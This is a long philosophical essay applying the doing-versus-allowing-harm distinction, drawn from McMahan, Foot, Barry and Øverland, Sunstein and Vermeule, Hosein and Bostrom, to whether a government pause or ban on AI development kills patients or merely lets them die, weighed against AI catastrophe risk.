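In one of Jeff McMahan's cases, a person jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a net underneath and leaves to help elsewhere, and the person's enemy then pulls the net away. The enemy never touches the victim, who was already falling, but still seems to kill him.

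Samuel Rickless describes a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive, all of whom will die without it. She unplugs the first patient to save the five. Although she acts, and the first patient dies as a result, she seems only to let him die.

McMahan also imagines a woman who has given her accountant full control of her money. She learns that, because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away 10% of her income to save lives in a poor village. She phones him and tells him not to. We may think badly of her, but she seems to let the villagers die rather than kill them.

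The enemy, the doctor and the woman all remove a barrier between someone and death, so removing a barrier can't be what makes the enemy a killer. But someone who only removes a barrier can still kill. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing something that was holding the mechanism back.

A legal pause is a little different, because it stops someone from bringing a net rather than taking away one that is already there. But the same disagreements arise, and *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sorts the main theories into four groups.

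### Theories that treat every case alike

Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the victim dies as a result of something the agent does. This gives the right answer about the enemy, and it would mean that a legislature does harm to patients by banning AI. But it also implies that the doctor kills her patient and that the woman kills the villagers by making a phone call.

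It would give equally odd results for AI companies. A firm that never started training a model would count as allowing patients to die, while a firm that cancelled the training an hour after starting would count as harming them. The patients would lose the same cure either way, and the firm would be making the same decision about its own computers.

Foot and Rickless count all removals of barriers as allowing harm, because the fatal sequence began elsewhere. They can easily explain the cases of the doctor and the woman, but the case of the enemy is a problem for them. Rickless argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He thinks that if a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people instead, we would say she let the first person die. Legislators who vote for a pause are more like the passer-by than the enemy, since they bear patients no malice and are trying to save more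 people.

Rickless makes an exception for the case where someone opens the trapdoor under a man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. The trapdoor is a barrier, but nothing threatens the man until it opens, so whoever opens it starts the fatal sequence. A pause doesn't seem to fall under this exception, because cancer threatens people with or without a pause.

### McMahan's three tests

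McMahan and Woollard think removing a barrier sometimes does harm and sometimes allows it. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan hoped a clearer account of the distinction would help defend it, though he suspected the intuitions behind it were less well grounded than one could wish.

He asks who provided the aid, whether it still needs anything from the provider, and whether it is already working. On his account, people who withdraw aid merely allow harm if the aid was their own and either still needed something from them or had not yet begun to work. The doctor provided the respirator, and her patient still needs it. The woman's money is her own and has not yet reached the village. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm.

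A state that forbids companies to develop a cure is in the same position as the enemy, because the cure would not have come from the state. The cure is not yet working, but on McMahan's account this matters only when people withdraw their own aid. Woollard's account may be more favourable to a ban. She thinks the absence of a barrier can be part of a harmful sequence if, for example, the barrier belonged to the victim. A cure that nobody has invented hardly belongs to the patient.

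McMahan also accepts that one person can withdraw aid on behalf of another. If a donor whose body is keeping a patient alive asks a doctor to disconnect them, the doctor lets the patient die, just as the donor would have by disconnecting himself. This could matter for AI because some developers have asked governments to help slow them down. If every developer asked for a ban, the state would be withdrawing their aid on their behalf, and McMahan would probably say that it allowed the deaths. In practice, some developers would refuse, and the state would be stopping them against their will.

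Persson and Savulescu, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), object that McMahan's tests depend on who owns what. McMahan says that a life-support machine that runs by itself still needs something from its provider as long as it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. Persson and Savulescu suspect that he calls some withdrawals of aid letting die only because he already thinks they are permissible. His account also implies that a man lets fish die if he bred them himself and takes them out of his aquarium, but kills fish if he takes them out of the sea. If a sea fish had slipped into the aquarium and he emptied it, he would kill that fish and let the others die.

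This objection matters for AI because people disagree about whether developers have a right to build dangerous systems. If a ban does harm only because developers have that right, it is circular to argue that they have the right because a ban does harm.

### A category between doing and allowing

Other philosophers think these cases are neither ordinary doings nor ordinary allowings. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, argues that preventing a rescue does harm and infringes the victim's right against interference, but is morally no worse than letting the victim die. If he is right, Foot and Quinn cannot explain the asymmetry by saying that rights against interference are stronger than rights to help.

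According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanser makes an exception when the victim needs resources that don't belong to the person who withholds them. A ban on private AI development falls under this exception, since the computers and the engineers' labour don't belong to the state. Timothy Hall also thinks it matters who has a right to the resources, but he holds that limits on denying people resources, unlike limits on killing them, don't come from rights that people have independently of politics. That would seem to give a government more freedom to decide who may use computing power than to decide whom it may kill.

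The closest comparison to a ban on AI is probably a trade barrier. In 2003 a New York Times editorial said that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. Barry and Øverland's *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?* examines whether such claims could be true, assuming that trade policies do lead to deaths.

Barry and Øverland think a person does harm when an unbroken causal process leads from something she did to the victim's injury. A rich country does harm if it pollutes the sea and people in a poor country die from eating the fish. If there were starving people on Venus and we failed to help them, we would only be allowing harm. A tariff is different from both because the rich country acts, but its action stops trade that would have kept people alive. They call this enabling harm, a term they use both for removing barriers to harm and for preventing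 rescues.

Some philosophers argue that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Suppose a runaway cart will crush your arm unless you stop it with a rock. On their view, you may use a loose rock, even if that means allowing a stranger to die whom you could have saved with it. But if the rock is already protecting her from another cart, taking it would enable her death, and you may not do that to save your arm.

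Enabling harm is still easier to justify than doing it. If a rock would stop a car with one person in it from going over a cliff, Barry and Øverland think you may move the rock to save two people in another car, although you may not kill one person to save two. Similarly, if a tariff would save 10,000 lives in one poor country and lead to 1,000 more deaths in another, they think a government may impose it, whereas few people would let a government kill 1,000 people to save 10,000. By the same reasoning, a government could ban AI to prevent more deaths than the ban would lead to, but not merely to protect established companies from competition.

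Barry and Øverland also discuss what a policy should be compared with. The philosopher Thomas Pogge compares it with the best feasible alternative. They imagine a poor country where 10,000 people die each year without trade, 6,000 with free trade and 2,000 with a more generous trade agreement. On Pogge's view, a rich country that agrees to free trade contributes to 4,000 deaths, even though it also prevents 4,000, whereas a country that refuses to trade at all contributes to none.

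If we applied Pogge's standard to AI, every safety rule that made medical progress slower than it could possibly be would count as contributing to deaths, while a country that never developed any AI would contribute to none. That is a good reason to reject the standard, but rejecting it does little to defend a ban. A ban stops work that companies are already doing, so its critics don't need to compare it with an ideal policy.

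### How people classify a blocked escape

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people recognise this middle category. In each of three experiments, 240 Americans each read one short story about a runaway cart that injures a man called Tom. Depending on the version, another man, John, pushes the cart, fails to stop it, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the way. In half of the stories John knows what will happen and could easily avoid it, and in the other half he couldn't have known.

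The story in which John blocks Tom's escape is the most like a ban. When people had to choose between doing and allowing harm, 60% said John did harm if he knew what would happen, and 40% said so if he didn't. When they could also choose enabling harm, it was the most popular answer in both versions, chosen by 53% when John knew and 77% when he didn't.

In the third experiment, people rated from one to seven how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

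| What John does | If he knows | If he couldn't have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removes the rock | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Fails to stop the cart | 4.27 | 2.63 |

People therefore judged that knowingly blocking an escape was about as bad as pushing the cart, while unknowingly blocking it was no worse than failing to stop the cart. But only 30 people read each version. And when John pushed the cart without knowing that Tom was there, 53% called that enabling harm too, so some of them may have used the term for any unintended harm.

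Legislators considering a pause don't fit either version of the story. They may know that some patients will die, but unlike the John who knows, they have a serious reason for what they are doing. People's opinion of a ban probably depends more on whether they accept that reason than on whether the ban resembles a push or a blocked escape.

### Four choices about AI

The table applies the four groups of theories to AI. The entries extend the theories and are not verdicts the philosophers have given. The first three rows concern patients who die for lack of a cure, and the last concerns people who die in an AI catastrophe.

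| Choice | Quinn and Bennett | Foot and Rickless | McMahan and Woollard | Theories with a third category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm holds back its own model | Allowing, unless it stops work already under way | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing, or close to it |
| A state withdraws its own support | Doing | Allowing | Allowing | In between, but close to allowing |
| A state forbids others to build | Doing | Allowing | Doing for McMahan, less clear for Woollard | In between, and harder to justify than allowing |
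| A state does not regulate | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |

The theories largely agree about a firm that holds back its own model. Even a firm that has started work on a cure may usually stop. McMahan describes a swimmer who tries to save a drowning man but has to push him away when he panics and threatens to drown her too. McMahan thinks it absurd that trying to help could make her a killer. Persson and Savulescu reply that she might count as killing the man, but that the killing would be permissible. On both views, a firm may abandon a cure if developing it becomes too dangerous.

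If the firm has released a dangerous model, it may even have a duty to withdraw it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes someone who has poisoned a teapot and can now either warn the one person who will drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn him, because otherwise she will have killed him. Similarly, a firm that discovers a lethal fault in its own system may have to shut the system down even if more people would benefit from keeping it running.

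A state that ends its own research grants is like the woman who phones her accountant, except that patients helped pay for the research through their taxes. Barnett's critic allowed that people may have a right to scientific work already funded by public money. If so, a government that shelved a nearly finished, publicly funded cure would wrong patients more than one that declined to fund a speculative project.

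According to all the theories, a state that doesn't regulate AI merely allows a catastrophe. That would be harder to say of a state that supplied the developers with computing power. Barry and Øverland think that giving someone the means to do harm is especially hard to justify, and that you may not hand a loaded gun to a likely killer even to save your own life.

The theories disagree most about a state that forbids others to build AI. The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm counts against developers, who would do harm in a catastrophe, but it can also count against a ban. If a legislature considers only its own conduct, a ban may do harm to patients, while inaction would only allow the catastrophe.

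Whether a ban does harm or only enables it can make a large difference to the break-even point. If a ban does harm and a death that someone causes counts five times as much as one they allow, the break-even point for a year's delay rises from 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk to 3.75. If a ban only enables harm, the figure would be somewhere in between, or would stay at 0.75 if Foot and Rickless are right.

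### A cure that does not exist yet

The net and the respirator already exist, and the surgeon is ready to operate. Most of the cures that a pause would delay don't exist yet, and nobody can say which patients they would save. A ban can therefore seem to take nothing away from anyone.

A small change to McMahan's case gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the firefighter has no net and is about to make one out of some canvas when the enemy locks him in a shed. The person who jumped dies because the net was never made. The enemy still seems to have done something much worse than refuse to help.

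The likelihood of the rescue matters more. If the firefighter had only a one in ten chance of finishing the net in time, the enemy took away a one in ten chance of survival. A scientist who retires early usually takes away much less, because someone else may make the same discovery soon afterwards. A ban that applies to every developer leaves nobody to take over, so comparing it to a scientist's retirement makes the ban look more innocent than it is.

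The comparison with a surgeon makes a ban look worse than it is, because the surgeon has agreed to operate on a particular patient who is counting on him. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that protection will remain in place or arrive. A patient who turned down another treatment to join a trial of an AI-designed drug would have a strong complaint if a pause cancelled the trial. Someone who only hopes that AI will one day cure ageing would have a weaker complaint, because they have not given anything up.

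A pause in training new frontier models would therefore be easier to justify to patients than one that withdrew medical tools they already relied on, because it would mostly delay cures that nobody had yet promised. But patients who die for lack of a cure lose their lives whether or not anyone promised it to them, so if a pause delayed enough cures, the lack of a promise would do little to excuse it.

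### Stopping a dangerous rescuer

In most of these cases, the rescuer endangers no one else. When Barnett said that someone who delayed a cure would harm him, another commenter replied that this assumed the cure could be developed without serious risks to others, which is what the debate is about.

Barry and Øverland discuss a case in which your friend's child is rolling downhill in a shopping cart while an arrow flies towards a man called Bill. If the cart keeps rolling, the arrow will hit the child instead of Bill. You grab the cart, and Bill dies. You have stopped something that would have saved his life, but this seems permissible.

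An extension of Foot's jeep case illustrates the same point about a rescuer. Suppose the driver, on her way to save five drowning people, refuses to stop for the man stuck on the road, and a police officer blocks her way. The man lives and the five drown. The officer has prevented a rescue, just as the man with the gun does when he stops the surgeon.

Most people who agree with Foot would presumably say the officer acted rightly. Barry and Øverland say that we may generally use proportionate force to stop people from killing, even people who don't realise they are about to kill someone. The five people in the water had a claim to help, but not to help that involved running someone over. The officer stopped a rescue that nobody was entitled to carry out. Even if this counts as doing harm to the five, it is not a wrongful killing.

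The argument depends on the officer holding the driver to the standard that applies to her own conduct. If he instead treated the person she would kill as just another death he was allowing, he would compare one death with five and let her through. His official authority isn't essential, since a passer-by could block the road for the same reason.

If a state may do the same to developers, the extra weight goes to the deaths they would cause, and the break-even point falls to 0.15 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation, rather than rising to 3.75. The threshold for justifying a ban can therefore be 25 times higher or lower, depending on whose conduct we apply the same weight to. The police officer's case is a reason to prefer the lower figure when the developers would be acting wrongly.

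A consequentialist would object that the officer should have let the driver through. But consequentialists reject the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm, so they cannot add the objection that a pause does harm rather than allowing it. People who accept the asymmetry have to apply it to the developers as well.

The case is harder when the driver will probably not hit anyone. Suppose the road is foggy and there is a 5% chance that she will run somebody over. Ambulance drivers sometimes take risks to save lives, and we don't usually think they should stop whenever an accident is possible. For a 5% chance of killing one person to outweigh five lives, a death she caused would have to count 100 times as much as one she failed to prevent. An officer who stopped her would be hard to distinguish from the man who threatens the surgeon.

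A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is much worse than this, because everyone is on the road, including the people waiting for rescue. It amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A one-year pause could lead to roughly 60 million deaths, but if it removed the whole risk, it would prevent more than six times as many and would be justified even if all deaths counted equally.

If the pause removed only half a percentage point of risk, it would prevent 40 million expected deaths. The pause would then fail if all deaths counted equally, but pass if the state could hold developers to the five-to-one standard. Whether the state could do so depends on how large a risk developers may impose on others, which Quinn's argument doesn't settle.

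The argument also limits how long a pause can last. Once the man has moved off the road, the driver may go on, and an officer who still holds her back is preventing a rescue she is entitled to carry out. Similarly, if developers could show that their systems were safe enough, the state would need a different justification for keeping the ban. Patients who died for lack of a cure would then have much the same complaint against the state as the surgeon's patient has against the gunman.

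## Whether governments may rely on the distinction

The police officer's case assumes that a government, like a person, sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it. Some legal scholars deny this because they think a government is always choosing between policies, so it can never excuse itself by saying that it did nothing.

### Eighteen murders for every execution

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2006), the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule drew on a study of more than 3,000 American counties, which estimated that each execution prevents about 18 murders. They argued that if this estimate is right, a state that refuses to execute murderers condemns many innocent people to death, and capital punishment may be morally obligatory.

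The estimate is doubtful. Other studies they cited put the figure at 14 or 5, and in 2008 Sunstein himself concluded, with the economist Justin Wolfers, that the data don't establish any deterrent effect. *Further Notes on the Sunstein and Wolfers Death Penalty Op-Ed* lists their evidence. But the moral argument doesn't depend on the estimate, because it concerns what a government should do if a policy would save more people than it killed.

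Suppose a government can choose between two packages of policies against murder. Package A contains prison sentences, life without parole and programmes to prevent reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty, and fewer people die under it. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that an official who picks Package A has chosen a whole set of laws, knowing that more people will die under it, and has not merely omitted something. They compare her to a monarch who defines murder, fixes the punishments and sets the limits of self-defence, but then claims a private person's freedom not to intervene when her subjects kill each other.

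They concede that the distinction may make sense for private people, partly because a general duty to help others would badly restrict their liberty. But an official can't complain that her liberty suffers when citizens ask her to protect them from violence.

Half of Woollard's defence of the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm is hard to apply to governments. She argued that a duty to help puts a person's body and belongings at other people's service, but a government has no body, and its resources are arguably there to serve its citizens. The other half still holds, because citizens' bodies belong to them, and a government that kills someone intrudes on what belongs to that person, just as a private killer does.

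### Leaving AI alone is also a policy

A legislature that lets companies develop AI has also chosen a package of policies. Its courts enforce the companies' contracts, its police keep intruders out of their data centres, and its laws decide who pays when a system injures somebody. Sunstein and Vermeule say that a court that refuses to stop a factory from polluting a homeowner's air gives the factory a right to pollute. Similarly, a state that permits risky AI development gives developers a right to impose the risk. Subsidising or restricting the work is also an act.

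This argument builds on an earlier book, *The Cost of Rights*, in which Holmes and Sunstein (1999) argue that all legally enforceable rights cost money, including rights against the state itself. Prisoners are safe from brutal guards only if other officials supervise the guards. When American schools stopped students from wearing black armbands in protest at the Vietnam War, the students needed the Supreme Court to overrule the school authorities. Holmes and Sunstein conclude that protection "against" government is "unthinkable without protection 'by' government". They also think governments create property rights by deciding who owns what, so a market without government makes as little sense as chess without rules.

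If governments can't rely on any such distinction, they have to count a patient's death and a death in an AI catastrophe equally, even if private individuals don't have to. The break-even point for a year's delay then returns to 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Opponents of a ban can't object that it kills patients while inaction only allows a catastrophe, and supporters can't reply that cancer, rather than the ban, kills the patients.

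Steiker (2005), who criticizes Sunstein and Vermeule in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, does not dispute their general premise that government is a distinctive moral agent. Steiker objects to extending it from civil regulation to criminal punishment, where the state kills on purpose. Rules about AI are mostly civil regulation, so the argument may work better for AI than for executions.

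Others think Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, cites an estimate that 12,545 people died on American roads between 1995 and 2005 because Congress had repealed the national speed limits. He thinks Sunstein and Vermeule have to say that the government killed these people. Sunstein and Vermeule could answer that what we call these deaths doesn't matter, as long as we count them. They accept that a large road-building project will predictably kill some workers and may still be worth it.

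But counting lives does not rule out some terrible policies. The critique *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that treating killing and failing to save as equivalent would justify other injustices by the state besides executions. A government could, for example, force people into lethal medical experiments whenever this would bring a cure soon enough to save more lives than the experiments took.

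### Acting without doing harm

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein accepts that protecting people from the state takes a great deal of state action. He thinks this defeats arguments that rely on the difference between acts and omissions, but not those that rely on the difference between doing and allowing harm.

He imagines accidentally driving onto the pavement towards a pedestrian. He has to act to avoid killing the man, perhaps by steering into a wall and wrecking the car he needed to rescue two other people. If he doesn't turn the wheel, he still kills the pedestrian. Similarly, a state may need judges and inspectors to avoid locking up innocent people, but when it does lock one up, it harms him in a way that it doesn't harm the victim of a crime it failed to prevent. Alan Ryan had made a similar point in *Counting the cost of feeling free* (Times Higher Education,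 1999), his review of Holmes and Sunstein's book. He argued that the right not to be tortured by officials is a right to have them do nothing, however much it costs to train and supervise them.

Hosein gives much the same answer to the two packages. They show that fewer people would have died if the official had chosen differently. But fewer people would also have died if Foot's driver had run over the man on the road to save five others from drowning, and she doesn't kill the five by stopping. Hosein adds that the driver may not run the man over even if she is a police officer or firefighter on duty. If the distinction didn't apply to officials, being on duty would change what she may do.

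His reply rules out a bad argument on each side of the AI debate. A state acts when it enforces AI companies' contracts, but that doesn't make it the source of what a runaway system does. Nor does a ban do harm to patients just because passing it is an act.

### Who stands between the state and a death

Someone might still say that a state is so involved in everything its citizens do that it shares responsibility for their deaths. A tax on cigarettes changes where people shop and work, and so eventually affects who encounters a murderer.

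Hosein points out that the decisions of churches, banks and sports clubs have such effects too. If he accidentally trips a woman at an airport, making her miss her flight, and someone murders her while she waits for another, he isn't her killer, because the murderer's choice comes between the stumble and her death. To be an accomplice, Hosein would have to do something more specific, such as encourage the murderer or deliberately give him the means, as the Sudanese government did when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur.

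This point helps a government that doesn't regulate AI, because if a company releases a system that kills people, the company's decision comes between the legislature's inaction and the deaths. The excuse is weaker than in the airport case, though, because nobody could have foreseen the murder, whereas AI executives have publicly warned governments about the danger.

Pointing to somebody else's choice does little to defend a government that bans AI. When a patient dies of a disease that AI might have helped cure, nobody else has chosen the death, since the companies stopped work only because the law made them. Supporters of the ban can still say that the disease is the source of the death.

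Hosein also considers a state that doesn't require seat belts. More people die as a result, but he thinks the state is less responsible because people can decide whether to wear one. People don't have that choice with AI, whether or not governments slow it, because they can't take a drug that nobody has been allowed to invent or opt out of a catastrophe.

States also prevent people from protecting themselves. In another of Hosein's examples, a mother has good reason to believe that her child's father, who has custody, is abusing the child. The law forbids her to rescue the child herself, and the authorities act too late. The state looks rather like someone who restrains a victim during an attack.

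Both sides of the debate over AI can complain that the government stops people from protecting themselves. A ban prevents patients from paying a company to look for a cure, as they would willingly do. But the law already restrains people who fear a catastrophe, since it would punish them for breaking into a data centre and disabling the machines.

Hosein replies that the state wrongs nobody by restricting self-help if it does so fairly and for everyone's security. This is a good defence of the law against raiding data centres, but a less convincing one of a long ban on AI, because a patient with two years to live gains little from a lower risk of catastrophe in ten years and may lose his only chance of a cure. A ban could still be fair to him, as quarantine can be fair to someone who would rather go out, but its supporters can't simply say that it makes each person safer.

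### Whether permission makes the state responsible

Sunstein and Vermeule also argue that a state can come close to authorising killings without legalising them. If it punished the murder of African Americans with only token penalties, they say, there would be little difference between authorising those murders and failing to prevent them.

Hosein holds that a state doesn't authorise something merely by failing to forbid or prevent it, especially when it holds back out of respect for people's rights. He doesn't develop the point, but it is plausible, since a state that lets shops sell kitchen knives hasn't authorised stabbings.

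AI is a harder case than murder, because murder is illegal under both of Sunstein and Vermeule's policy packages, while training a dangerous model may be legal. But permission to train a model doesn't include permission to kill people with it, and the courts could still hold the company liable. A government that shielded AI companies from that liability would be much closer to one that punishes murder only lightly. It also couldn't claim to be respecting developers' rights unless developers have a right to impose the risk, which their critics deny.

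The Sanders and Casar bill would introduce licensing. If an approved system then killed people, the government could no longer say that it had merely failed to forbid the system. Licensing could therefore save many lives and still make the state more responsible for any disaster an approved system caused. That is hardly a reason to reject licensing, since a government that rejected it on that ground would be avoiding responsibility by leaving its citizens in more danger.

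### What a state owes its citizens

A government taxes its citizens, requires them to obey its laws and promises to protect them. Sunstein and Vermeule think it therefore has much less excuse than a bystander for failing to save lives. The political philosopher Robert Goodin had earlier argued that officials are obliged to "dirty their hands" for the public good, even when a private person would be wrong to do so.

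Hosein answers that a duty to protect someone is also an extra reason not to harm him. A bodyguard fails in her duty whether she lets somebody punch her employer or punches him herself. The state's special duties therefore add equally to its reasons not to do harm and its reasons not to allow it, so the balance between them doesn't change.

Hosein borrows another example from Michael Moore. A father poisons his eight-year-old son's Halloween candy to collect the life insurance. The mother has an antidote but withholds it because she has her own policy on the boy. Both parents owed their son protection, yet Moore and Hosein think the father is worse. Rachels would presumably disagree, since he saw no moral difference between Smith, who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and Jones, who lets his cousin drown for the same reason.

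Lee accepts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to governments, but thinks it carries less weight when the agent has a duty to protect the victims. In one of his cases, a prison guard tells Sophie that if she shoots another prisoner, he will free her five children from a camp where they may well die. Lee thinks her duty to her children might outweigh her duty not to kill. He also denies that a duty to protect someone adds to the reasons not to harm that person. If I owe you money and steal from you, he says, I have broken the rule against stealing but haven't yet failed to repay you.

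The bodyguard is probably the better comparison, because nobody can go on protecting a person they have killed, whereas a thief can still repay a debt. Lee thinks a father may not kill a stranger for organs that would save his five children, so even on Lee's view a duty to protect does not always override the distinction.

With AI, the government owes this duty both to people who could die in a catastrophe and to people who could die of a disease that AI might have cured, and most citizens are in both groups. If Hosein is right, the duty gives the government more reason to prevent both kinds of death and more reason not to cause either.

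Foreigners are in a different position, because the government owes them no special protection. Hosein argues that special duties arise only within the limits set by other people's rights. He can promise someone his own iPod but not yours, and becoming Bob's bodyguard wouldn't permit him to break a stranger's leg for Bob's sake. By the same reasoning, a government that built a dangerous AI system to cure its own citizens couldn't use its duty to them to justify endangering everyone else.

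### Protection from danger and the search for cures

A government might still have a stronger duty to protect citizens from dangerous companies than to speed up medicine. Hosein observes that almost everyone thinks the state should protect people from murderers, while somewhat fewer think it must prevent deaths from famine or poor sanitation. Hobbes's idea that citizens obey the state in return for protection suggests a reason for the difference. A state that forbids people to stop a dangerous company by force must be ready to stop it for them. It has no matching duty to invent medicines as long as it leaves people free to look for them.

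A ban on AI would take away some of that freedom. When a state imprisons someone, even justly, it must feed him and keep him safe, because he can no longer look after himself. Similarly, a state that stopped companies from using advanced AI to search for cures would owe patients something in return, such as more public money for the research that remained legal. If Barnett is right that the big medical gains will come from general-purpose AI, such compensation would only partly make up for what patients lost.

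The duty to protect can't override everything else, or governments would have to ban cars. Suppose a government gave deaths from dangerous private activity twice the weight of deaths from lack of a cure. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.75 percentage points to 0.375. The government would accept many pauses that Barnett would reject, but it would still refuse a ten-year delay that reduced the risk by only one point.

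A government that halts AI development would also need good evidence of the danger. Lee argues that the state may hold the power to punish only if it respects certain limits, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, even when ignoring them would prevent more crimes. He compares this to a parent who sends a child to summer camp but insists that the staff ask before giving any medicine, knowing that the delay could sometimes be bad for the child. A state with the power to halt AI development could face similar conditions, such as publishing its evidence and renewing the ban by a vote every year. These conditions might lead to deaths if a legislature let a pause lapse shortly before a disaster. But without the conditions, patients would have little assurance that the pause would end once the danger had passed.

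## Benefits that come late and benefits that never come

Even if a pause in AI development ends on schedule, some patients will die before the treatments it delays arrive. Suppose a cure for cancer would have arrived in 2035, and a five-year pause delays it until 2040. By 2041 doctors have the same drug they would have had anyway, so for society the cure is only late. But cancer kills about ten million people a year, and the 50 million or so who die of it between 2035 and 2040 never get the drug.

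The loss falls unevenly, which an average doesn't show. If the drug would have given each of those 50 million patients another 20 years, the pause loses a billion years of life, or an average of about six weeks for each person now alive. But most people don't get cancer in that time and lose nothing. A woman who falls ill in 2038 and survives until 2040 gets the drug after two bad years.

Officials could ask the woman to accept the wait, since the pause also made her safer, and they could compensate her for it. They can't compensate a man who dies before the cure arrives, and hearing that it is on its way would hardly comfort him. Even if he has no right to a drug that nobody has invented, he can reasonably insist that those who delay it count his loss as 20 years of life and delay it no longer than safety requires.

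### Dying early and missing centuries

A cure for a cancer that kills people at 45 would give them the old age other people already expect, while a treatment that stopped ageing would give people centuries that nobody has ever had. Bostrom gives equal weight to a year gained either way, and the added centuries are why the tolerable risk in his simplest model reaches 97%.

Whether missing those centuries harms anyone depends on what harm is. On a comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On a baseline account, it harms them only if it leaves them below a certain level, such as good health or a normal lifespan.

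Suppose two people die during a pause. A woman dies of cancer at 45, when a cure would have let her live to 85. A man dies of old age at 90, when rejuvenation would have given him another 1,400 years. On the comparative account, both are harmed, and his harm is 35 times as large as hers. If we instead measure harm against a baseline of 80 years, she is harmed and he only misses a gain.

It is hard to believe that the man is the greater victim. On the comparative account, some ordinary decisions also count as harms. If an aunt plans to leave her nephew a house but leaves it to a charity instead, he is worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet few people would say she harmed him.

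Measuring harm against a baseline lifespan has its own problems. If the baseline is whatever lifespan is normal at the time, a government that kept rejuvenation from ever becoming normal would harm nobody. If it is a fixed 80 years, poisoning a healthy man of 90 doesn't harm him, which is absurd. A defender could add that taking away years someone would have had without our help is also a harm, as Kamm's distinction suggests. The poisoner would then count as doing harm, but not someone who declines to invent rejuvenation. A state that bans the work is again harder to classify.

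Missing a gain can still matter enormously to the person who misses it, and a consequentialist will count it whether we call it a harm or a missed gain. The distinction matters to people who think harms justify stronger complaints. For them, a pause that delays a treatment for childhood leukaemia needs more justification than one that delays rejuvenation for the same number of 90-year-olds. They also have reason to fear a catastrophe more than a delay, because a catastrophe would kill about two billion children, while most people who die of ordinary causes are already old.

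### Who can afford to wait

Bostrom accepts that no single launch date is best for everyone. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have more to gain from an early launch than healthy, comfortable people, who can wait.

In a rich country, the chance of dying within a year is roughly 0.1% for a 30-year-old and 10% for an 85-year-old. If a year's delay removes one percentage point of catastrophe risk, the 30-year-old gains about ten times as much as she loses by waiting, while the 85-year-old gains only about a tenth as much as he loses.

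People don't always want what these figures suggest they should. Häggström is 58, so he has more reason to hurry than most, but he opposes acceleration because he thinks an AI catastrophe could kill him before he is 65. Pierson wants delays despite her high risk of cancer. Both think the danger is greater, or the cures further away, than accelerationists do.

Bostrom concludes that poor people generally have more reason to want AI developed quickly, even though poor countries have younger populations and young people have more time to wait. Life expectancy at birth is over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in the average number of years people have left is smaller but still exists.

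That conclusion assumes that new treatments would reach them. A child who dies of measles today missed a vaccine that has existed since the 1960s, and inventing more medicines faster would not have saved her. Superintelligence might make treatment cheap enough to reach everyone, but Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of how countries would share its benefits.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom distinguishes this from diminishing returns, which mean that a hundred dollars usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. Even if a rich person without cash needed the money for a taxi and would benefit just as much, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person.

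Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because sick and old people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and can't wait for better odds. But it isn't obvious that the old are worse off than the young, since they have already had more life. He considers four ways of counting who is worse off.

| What makes a lifespan better | Who counts as worse off | Effect on the best launch date |
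|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later, unless other badly off people outweigh them |
| More years in total | In rich countries, people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, the "full cup" | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to the dose merely for having lived fewer years so far. Counting total years explains why, since without the drug both would die at the same age.

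On the total-years measure, the people in rich countries with the shortest expected lifespans may be those around 80. A person of 100 has already lived longer than a newborn probably will, while a child can look forward to decades of medical progress. If ordinary medicine were going to defeat ageing in 30 years, everyone who would die before then would also count as unlucky. That would favour speed, whereas Bostrom's earlier point was that such a breakthrough would make it worth waiting longer.

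On the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer, even for centuries, adds little. The young therefore have far more to lose from a dangerous launch than the old. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Survivors asked again a year later would give up even less.

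The study is good evidence that life keeps its value after 70, but it doesn't refute the weaker view that someone who has had 80 years has less to complain of than someone who dies at ten, however much both want to live. Bostrom mentions a similar view, known as "fair innings", only in a footnote. He points out that on this view, a fair share would presumably rise to 500 years if people normally lived that long. But until they do, someone who dies at 90 has still had a fair share.

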